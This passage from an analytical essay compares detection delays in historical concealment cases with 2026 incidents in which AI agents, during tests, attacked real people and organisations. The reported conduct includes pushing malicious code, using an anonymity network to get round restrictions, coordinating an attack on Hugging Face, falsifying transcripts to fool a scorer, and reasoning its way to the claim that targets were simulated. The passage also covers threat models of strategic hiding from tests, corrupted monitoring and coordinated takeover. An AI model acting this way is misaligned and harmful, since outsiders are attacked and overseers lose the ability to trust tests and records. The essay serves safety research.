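The agent had also sent traffic through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. This traffic stood out at AISI because it used the network, and security monitoring there flagged it on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

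Concealment therefore added little or nothing to AISI's three-day delay, and probably shortened it. The delay came from measurement, because AISI had no system designed to monitor these tests as they ran. An outsider had already recognised the code as malicious, but people outside AISI could only reject it, not stop the agent.

Something that hides an activity from one observer can draw another's attention to it, as the agent's use of an anonymity network did with AISI's security team. Keystone's armed guards also drew the examiners' attention, but the examiners took years to find out what was behind the obstruction. AISI only had to read the agent's transcript. An agent that knew what the security team was looking for might have avoided the network, and could then have gone unnoticed for much longer than three days.

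AISI had some warning. According to the dates on its blog, AISI published its study of cheating on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. The study found models attacking machines that were not their targets. OpenAI disclosed its own intrusion the same day. AISI later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

### Why did newer models behave better?

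AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AISI took the transcript of the most serious run and stopped it just before the model submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary of past work that the model would continue from, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

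When asked about an attack after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An inspector who only asked Mythos 5 about such an attack would have been wrongly reassured.

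The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task.

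They also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It rose in later OpenAI models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

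AISI and Anthropic disagree about the improvement in Anthropic's models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. The company had offered some evidence for this in September, when it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of the training.

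Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training for the good behaviour of the Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5, because evaluation awareness rose at the same time. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the invented scenarios. The later models did so much more often, and they might be behaving well because they suspect a test.

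Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a comparison between generations of models, because the researchers changed the training themselves. But they still measured the outcome with a test, and training might improve the score partly by making the model better at recognising tests.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the invented scenarios, but they frequently continued the attack in the replay of the real incident, perhaps because it was already under way when they took over. Opus 5.5 didn't, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested.

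A model that suspects a scenario is fake can also look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of the invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have held back from a real target. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

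### OpenAI's earlier warnings

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents than the others. On 8 July the company began tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Because of errors in the test, many of them had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent set up an improvised message board that evening, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. Growing from one agent to 50 takes between five and six doublings, so the number of agents using the board probably doubled at least once an hour at first.

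Growth then slowed because the number of running agents was limited. About 1,200 eventually joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 July, some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Activity on the board had dropped substantially by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs ended.

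OpenAI had not yet noticed. On 19 July it detected suspicious activity inside its own systems, where a different internal model was also misbehaving, and halted its hacking tests. It made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI had discovered the earlier incident through a later one, even though the 70,000 messages were stored on its own infrastructure. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks.

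Most of the 11 or 12 days therefore looks like measurement delay. But OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and June and did not act on them before the intrusion. METR could not examine all of this history because its investigation excluded everything before 26 June, as well as earlier incidents during training. If the signs in May were an early stage of the same problem, the delay was at least seven weeks.

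A warning that someone sees but does not understand does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of delay. The instrument worked and someone read the result, but time was lost in interpreting it. This is closest to measurement delay, though more sensors would not have helped. The Eritrean health ministry lost time in the same way when it first blamed the missing malaria results on faulty tests.

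Anthropic had a similar problem with its training. Its monitors flagged faulty training tasks, such as ones a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to its incidents.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge such lapses unfairly. A company that trains models all year presumably sees many strange results that lead to nothing, so a strange result in May looks more like a warning to someone who knows what happened in July. Investigating every such result would be expensive, and people who have chased many false alarms tend to dismiss the next alarm.

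### What so few cases can show

These six incidents prove that AI agents can attack real targets without anyone noticing for months, even when the agents don't try to hide it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 alone went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, about one in five. The conditions were very different. AISI had left internet access on, and some of its runs had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask a model to break into systems.

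Nine out of 43 is an imprecise estimate even for AISI's own test. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Those messages and OpenAI's message board also weaken an advantage that inspectors of AI seemed to have, which is that separate copies of a model cannot learn from one another's tests.

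The clean records are also weak evidence. The five other models AISI tested took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model with a one-in-four chance of misbehaving in any run would still have a clean record after nine runs about one time in 13.

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is more reassuring, but it is hard to say by how much. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Its designers already knew about those four. Claude did the closer reading, and it might accept the same bad reasons that Mythos 5 gave for its actions. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misconduct that stayed inside the company's own systems.

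As with corporate fraud, these are only the cases that somebody caught. They also exclude long delays, because an incident that began in 2026 and was known by early December went undetected for at most about 11 months. One that takes two years to find will come to light in 2028.

METR may be able to reduce some of this uncertainty. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, lets it interview staff and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings yet.

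## What the cases share, and what is left of the comparisons with AI

Detection took between three days and 17 years in the cases described so far. The AI incidents had the shortest delays, partly because an incident from 2026 cannot yet have gone unnoticed for years.

| Case | Detection delay | Main kind | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in two cryptographic protocols | 12 and 17 years | Measurement | Experts read the messages as a cheat would |
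| BSE infecting people | Probably more than 10 years | Passive | The first patients fell ill |
| Volkswagen's diesels | Just over 7 years | Adversarial and measurement | Road tests, then an employee's admission |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Several years | Adversarial and measurement | Inspectors gained wider powers after a war |
| Illegal CFC-11 | A little over 5 years | Adversarial and measurement | Air samples from remote stations |
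| Swedish chlamydia variant | 4 to 6 years | Selection for undetectability | A second test, after cases fell unexpectedly |
| Keystone's insolvency | Nearly 3 years | Adversarial and measurement | Examiners asked the loan servicers |
| Eritrean malaria parasites without *hrp2* | About 2 years from the first reports | Selection for undetectability | Microscopes and genetic tests |
| Anthropic's January incident | 6 to 8 months | Measurement | Staff gathered transcripts for METR |
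| Anthropic's other three incidents | Up to 3 or 4 months | Measurement | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review |
| OpenAI's message board and intrusion | 11 or 12 days | Measurement | OpenAI noticed a later incident |
| AISI's test agents | About 3 days | Measurement | Security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

In every case of concealment, someone else could have made a revealing measurement sooner. Examiners could have asked Keystone's loan servicers about its loans years earlier, and regulators could have measured a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. The longest delays were in the two protocols, where nobody was hiding anything. The table includes only concealment that was eventually discovered.

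Calendar time is a poor guide to how far a danger grew. If Keystone's losses grew as fast as its assets, they doubled about one and a half times while the bank was insolvent. The message board used by OpenAI's agents grew from one agent to about 1,200, more than ten doublings, within the 11 days before the company noticed anything. The number of agents doesn't measure harm, but a delay of days can matter as much as a delay of years if the danger grows fast enough.

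### How the delays differ

Better detectors help least with physical delay. A test that found vCJD in the appendix might shorten a delay of roughly 17 years by two. Measurement delay can end almost at once, as it did when Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look. With concealment, however, the hider can respond to a new detector. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antivirus companies that set up decoy computers to attract viruses. Some viruses are designed to distinguish the decoys from real targets, so the companies keep making the decoys more sophisticated.

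Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that defending against chance and defending against an adversary also call for different ways of spending a budget. Against chance, the defender should concentrate on priority sites. Suppose trouble is equally likely at two plants, but a day's inspection finds twice as much of it at plant A as at plant B. An inspector worried only about accidents should spend every day at plant A for as long as that ratio holds, but a cheat who knows this will use plant B.

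Past delays predict future ones best when nobody can influence how long they last. The incubation period of BSE in cattle, for example, was much the same before and after the feed ban. A measurement delay will recur if people go on measuring in the same way, but AISI's three-day delay is a poor guide to its next incident, because the models and the monitoring have both changed since. Predictions are least reliable when someone is hiding the problem. The delay then depends on what each side knows about the other, and an account of how investigators caught one cheat can help the next avoid detection.

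People who concealed something seldom chose when it was discovered. Keystone's managers and Volkswagen's engineers would have continued for longer if they could. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, HP came closer to choosing when its customers would find out. Some of its printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and later rejected them, because HP had programmed a software update to start blocking them only several months after installation.

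Selection can look like planning of this sort. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, so the weeds that remain come to resemble the crop. Kovařík and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter to the farmer whether the weed reasons about deception. Wiener describes the general effect in *Progress and Entropy*, the chapter that contains his two devils. Natural selection removes whatever is badly adapted, and the pattern left behind appears to have a purpose. Unlike a planner, though, a weed cannot choose to act when the farmer is away.

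Threats of punishment can deter people such as bankers and foam producers, but they have no effect on prions. Most of the hiders in the table also had to keep doing something that left a trace. Keystone had to pay its depositors, foam containing CFC-11 leaked, and Volkswagen's customers drove their cars on public roads. Investigators could therefore find evidence that the hiders did not control. An AI system that was only waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would leave no such trace, because it would not yet be doing anything wrong. Writers concerned about misaligned AI worry most about this kind of hider, and none of the twelve rows describes one.

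### What a clean record proves

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous, and evaluators have a test that catches a share *c* of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.1 × (1 − *c*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *c*) + 0.9].

The result depends heavily on whether the system is hiding.

| Evidence | Chance that the system is dangerous |
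|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One pass on a test that catches 80% | 2.2% |
| Five passes on independent tests that each catch 80% | 0.004% |
| One pass by a system that, if dangerous, hides and is caught 10% of the time | 9.1% |
| Five passes by such a system on tests it recognises alike | 9.1% |

In the last row, a system that passes one test passes all five for the same reason, so the other four passes provide no further evidence.

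Evaluators don't usually know which row applies. Suppose that a quarter of dangerous systems hide in this way. One pass reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 4.0 per cent, and five reduce it to 2.4 per cent. After that, more tests of the same kind make almost no difference, because 99.9 per cent of the remaining risk comes from systems that hide. Even a small chance of hiding limits how far repeated passes can reduce the risk. If only one dangerous system in 100 hides, five passes leave a risk of about 0.1 per cent, nearly 30 times the figure for independent tests.

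Kovařík and colleagues work through a similar example in more detail. A company has built an AI coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no deliberate security flaw, uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws at random in 1 per cent of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, and a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant could always tell a test from a real task, it would behave well in every test, and a clean record would leave the odds even.

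They then suppose that the company manages to make the tests indistinguishable from real work. A misaligned assistant that gains only from inserting flaws now has to choose one probability, *p*, of doing so in any task. It does best by maximising

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p*,

its chance of passing all the tests multiplied by the share of real tasks it then corrupts. The best value of *p* is 1/1,001. With that value it passes about 37 per cent of the time and afterwards inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 tasks. A clean record would lower the chance of misalignment only from 50 to about 27 per cent. Realistic tests thus do more to limit the harm than to establish that the system is safe. Had the assistant been able to recognise the tests, it could have corrupted all 10,000 tasks.

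Tests are rarely that realistic. If the assistant expects that real use will eventually show it something that could never appear in a test, it can behave well until then. Kovařík and colleagues show that adding more tests may then not improve the company's chance of catching it at all. They call their models basic illustrations and warn against trusting a result about a model that does not hold in reality.

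Rare failures are hard to rule out even when nothing is being concealed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on 520 prompts separates two possible rates of misbehaviour, one twice the other. If the rates are one prompt in 100 and one in 200, someone who gave the higher rate a 10 per cent chance should reduce that to 0.8 per cent. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the 10 per cent falls only to 7.9 per cent. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve its odds. The method assumes roughly independent trials. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal only that policy.

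The alternative is to use tests that better separate safe systems from dangerous ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would get a dangerous model to misbehave 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent. One failed attempt would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. But if the team succeeded 90 per cent of the time against both kinds of model, a failure would be no evidence of safety.

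Independence is also hard to achieve in practice. Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions whether the company's tests can be treated as independent, since several measured overlapping abilities.

### Weeks without a major incident

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws an inference of this kind from real evidence. Anthropic had assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own initiative in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities. METR (2026) repeats this in the summary it published with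 the review in March.

The tests alone had not satisfied METR. It thought that models could probably recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, which made good behaviour in them less informative. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment, and METR marked its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain". Anthropic had also tried to measure whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to pass testing but still do so at least once in wider use, like the assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' example. Opus 4.6 scored low, but Anthropic did not trust the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

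Public use tests some things well. With so many users, a model that often harmed people through carelessness would probably have done so visibly within weeks. If it had been far more capable than Anthropic believed, some users would have had good reason to show it off. But public use could not distinguish a safe model from one waiting for a better opportunity to do harm, because neither would have caused visible trouble in those weeks.

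The January incident involved an early version of the same model. It happened before METR received the first draft on 11 February, but nobody knew about it until August. It doesn't refute METR's remark, which was about public use, because it occurred in a test and was not a catastrophe. METR had also written, correctly, that there might be misbehaviour nobody had yet detected.

The incident does show how long such events can go undetected. Suppose that half of all serious incidents become known within six months, with the same chance of discovery every week. Only about 10 per cent would become known in the first four weeks. Four weeks with no known incident would then lower the estimated risk of a serious incident from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent, the same as a pass by the hiding system in the table. This rate of discovery is probably too pessimistic for public use, where millions of people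 might notice something. But two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing.

With better records, finding no incidents would be stronger evidence that none had occurred. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. At 10 per cent, even a perfect monitor would miss nine out of ten isolated acts. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic (2026) later searched do little to fill this gap because, judging by the sources the company lists, they came mainly from testing and training.

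### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher describes an AI that conceals its danger only by waiting. He imagines years in which smarter machines cause fewer accidents. Self-driving cars crash less and military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, find that it behaves better as they make it more capable, and let it out. A weak AI cooperates because cooperation serves its goals, but once it is strong enough, it stops without warning. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*.

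If this is right, the AI will deliberately stay hidden until resistance can no longer stop it, so a visible catastrophe will come after the point of no return. Faster reporting will not shorten this delay, because the AI will wait as long as it needs to.

The argument requires an AI with a lasting goal, an accurate idea of its own strength and the self-control to behave well until the right moment. It also assumes that the AI would do better by waiting. Suppose an AI thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of success now and 20 per cent in six months. Waiting is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of surviving until then with its goal intact. Companies now replace their models every few months, and retraining might change the goal. An AI that expected to be replaced might therefore act early, when it would probably fail and people would learn from the attempt. Bostrom anticipates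 part of this objection, arguing that an AI might not mind its own termination if it expected its successor to have a similar goal, and might even deliberately malfunction in a way that led engineers to trust the next system too much.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit the story well. Bostrom's reassuring trend has not appeared consistently, since some newer models attacked outsiders more often than their predecessors in AISI's invented scenarios. The models in Anthropic's incidents attacked real targets during recorded tests instead of waiting for a strong position. They did so only to get the solution to an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. METR agreed with Anthropic that models trained by Anthropic's current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own in the near future. Models that misread their surroundings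 as badly as Mythos 5 did would probably also misjudge when to attack.

This is good evidence about the models that misbehaved, but much weaker evidence about the ones that did not, since a model behaving well for strategic reasons would also have a clean record. Good behaviour can never refute the theory, because the theory predicts it. People can only test the premises one at a time, for instance by checking whether models form lasting goals or how accurately they estimate their own strength. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does something similar for AI agents inside the companies that develop them. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity to assess whether agents could have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

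### Danger with nothing yet to hide

Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI's early good behaviour is sincere. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years the best way to do that is to be helpful and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

*Truth and Advantage*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this thought in reply to a draft of Karnofsky's article on measuring AI safety. Soares observes that if an AI could achieve more by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about the world. The operators can try to make it false, keep the AI from noticing it, or stop the AI from acting on it. He thinks all three are hard, and that the last two get harder as the AI gets better at learning facts and using them.

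Soares compares this to keeping an AI from learning that the Earth is round. A simple system will believe whatever flat-earth texts its developers give it. A better one learns some trigonometry, something about shadows and a map of Egypt, then combines them, as Eratosthenes did, to work out the Earth's circumference. Developers looking for early signs of the forbidden belief would have found only trigonometry and geography, which they wanted it to learn. Soares says this is not Karnofsky's King Lear problem, because the AI had nothing to conceal before it made the discovery. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* also uses *King Lear* to explain the treacherous turn.)

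The vocabulary of delays doesn't fit Soares's AI well. A cow incubating BSE is already infected, and a good enough test could in principle find the prions. But Soares's AI correctly passes its tests, because nothing is wrong with it yet. The detection delay begins only when the AI finds the advantage, and if it acts immediately, people may find out within minutes and still be too late. The review of DeepMind's safety case makes the related point that evaluations go out of date as models improve, so developers have to repeat them.

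Soares admits that he gives little defence of his central analogy, which is that an AI will find it as hard to ignore a useful advantage as to overlook a relevant truth. One objection is that many people know a lie would benefit them and don't tell it. Soares replies that training can make a mind avoid an act in familiar forms without preventing it in an abstract one. He supposes that Paul Tibbets's mother taught him not to hurt people, yet Tibbets went on to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The example shows that such a lesson can fail, but not how often it does. Soares also expects laboratories to be able to demonstrate the problem in advance, but says they cannot remove it without removing the abilities they want.

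### Corrupted sensors

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, has described how the instruments themselves could become unreliable. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk to other researchers, he imagines AI systems running factories, data centres, investment firms and much of any war. People understand these activities less and less, so they train the systems on results, letting a system act, measuring the outcome and rewarding the system if the measurement looks good.

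The system can then earn more reward either by improving the outcome or by corrupting the measurement. Christiano orders the ways of corrupting the measurement by how thorough a check each would defeat. A system might flatter the person who judges it, write code that breaks the tests meant to check that code, falsify the logs, or take over the server so that nobody can find out later what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems together remove people's ability to correct any record. The readings could then look normal throughout, because other AI systems would be doing most of the monitoring.

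People would notice most attempts along the way and penalise the system for them. Christiano says the penalties could teach the system either not to misbehave or not to get caught, and that it is unclear which. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and continued the behaviour. This is the outcome Christiano feared, though it is one result from one training set-up.

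He also expects the systems to deter one another for a time. At first, any system that attempted a takeover would fail, so all of them behave well. Once they could succeed by acting together, each would have a reason to join if it expected the others to, as in a coup. The shift could be sudden, and a war or some other shock might set it off. In this account, systems that are only deterred produce the same record before the shift as systems with no wish to take over.

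Christiano put the chance of such outcomes at tens of per cent and called them speculative. Unlike Bostrom, he thought clear experimental evidence would probably appear before they happened, if the problem was real. Some of that evidence has now appeared. The agents in the OpenAI incident, whose tampering METR documented, reached the stage of falsifying logs in Christiano's series, but they altered too little to stop investigators from reconstructing what happened.

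In Christiano's scenario, people gradually and publicly hand more of the measuring to AI, and so lose the kind of independent measurement that exposed the CFC-11 producers. At each step, they could decide to keep some instruments separate.

### Epidemics, warming and banks

The comparison with epidemics holds for growth, because copies of an AI agent, or messages that pass between agents, can multiply as fast as an infection. Back-calculation does not carry over, because it requires knowing what share of incidents is found within a given time. Suppose investigators find 20 incidents within a year of their start. If they normally find 10 per cent of incidents that quickly, there were about 200. If the systems have become better at escaping notice and the true share is 2 per cent, there were 1,000, but the 20 known cases look the same either way. For BSE, epidemiologists could estimate the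 share from other animals. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and training against known incidents would change the share.

The Swedish chlamydia variant is a better comparison for AI than an ordinary infection, because testing favoured the variant, as training may favour misbehaviour that developers don't see. Readers who think of an ordinary infection will expect too much from more testing. Even the comparison with the variant understates how hard misbehaviour is to detect if an AI can recognise a test it has never seen before, which the bacterium could not do.

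Global warming is a good comparison for cases where a society is committed to an effect before it appears. The oceans warm slowly, so if greenhouse gases stayed at today's concentrations, temperatures would keep rising for a long time. If emissions stopped altogether, concentrations would fall and much of that further warming would probably not happen, but the sea would still rise for centuries. A society that has let AI run its factories, defences and monitoring may likewise have lost the ability to change course before anything has gone wrong. The comparison also suits Soares's argument, in which the danger builds up without anyone concealing anything.

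Another decade of temperature data narrows the uncertainty about warming, because the climate does not change the readings to mislead anyone. Another decade of good behaviour from a strategist would not narrow the uncertainty about its goals, since it could be behaving well to hide them. Wiener thought scientists had to treat nature as an honourable enemy to do their work, but that this habit made them easy for unprincipled people to fool in war and politics. Someone who approached AI in the same way could make a similar mistake if an AI system ever did set out to deceive.

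Of the three familiar comparisons, the one with banks best shows why a good report may mean little, because it includes an opponent with a motive to hide the truth and a chance to learn from each inspection. But it is misleading about what limits the hider. Keystone had to find real money for its depositors, and an AI waiting to act has no such obligation. The AI needs computing power and has to leave traces on machines when it acts, but while it waits it can do exactly the work its owners are paying for.

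The bank's examiners also understood banking as well as anyone at Keystone and needed only to ask the right outsider. People examining a much more capable AI might not recognise the incriminating document even if they had it in front of them. They would have to rely on other AI systems, which might share its blind spots or, in Christiano's scenario, its interests. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, partly to reduce the risk of collusion. For now, people examining AI have the advantage in many respects, since they can copy a model, replay its work and inspect its activations, none of which the OCC could do to a banker.
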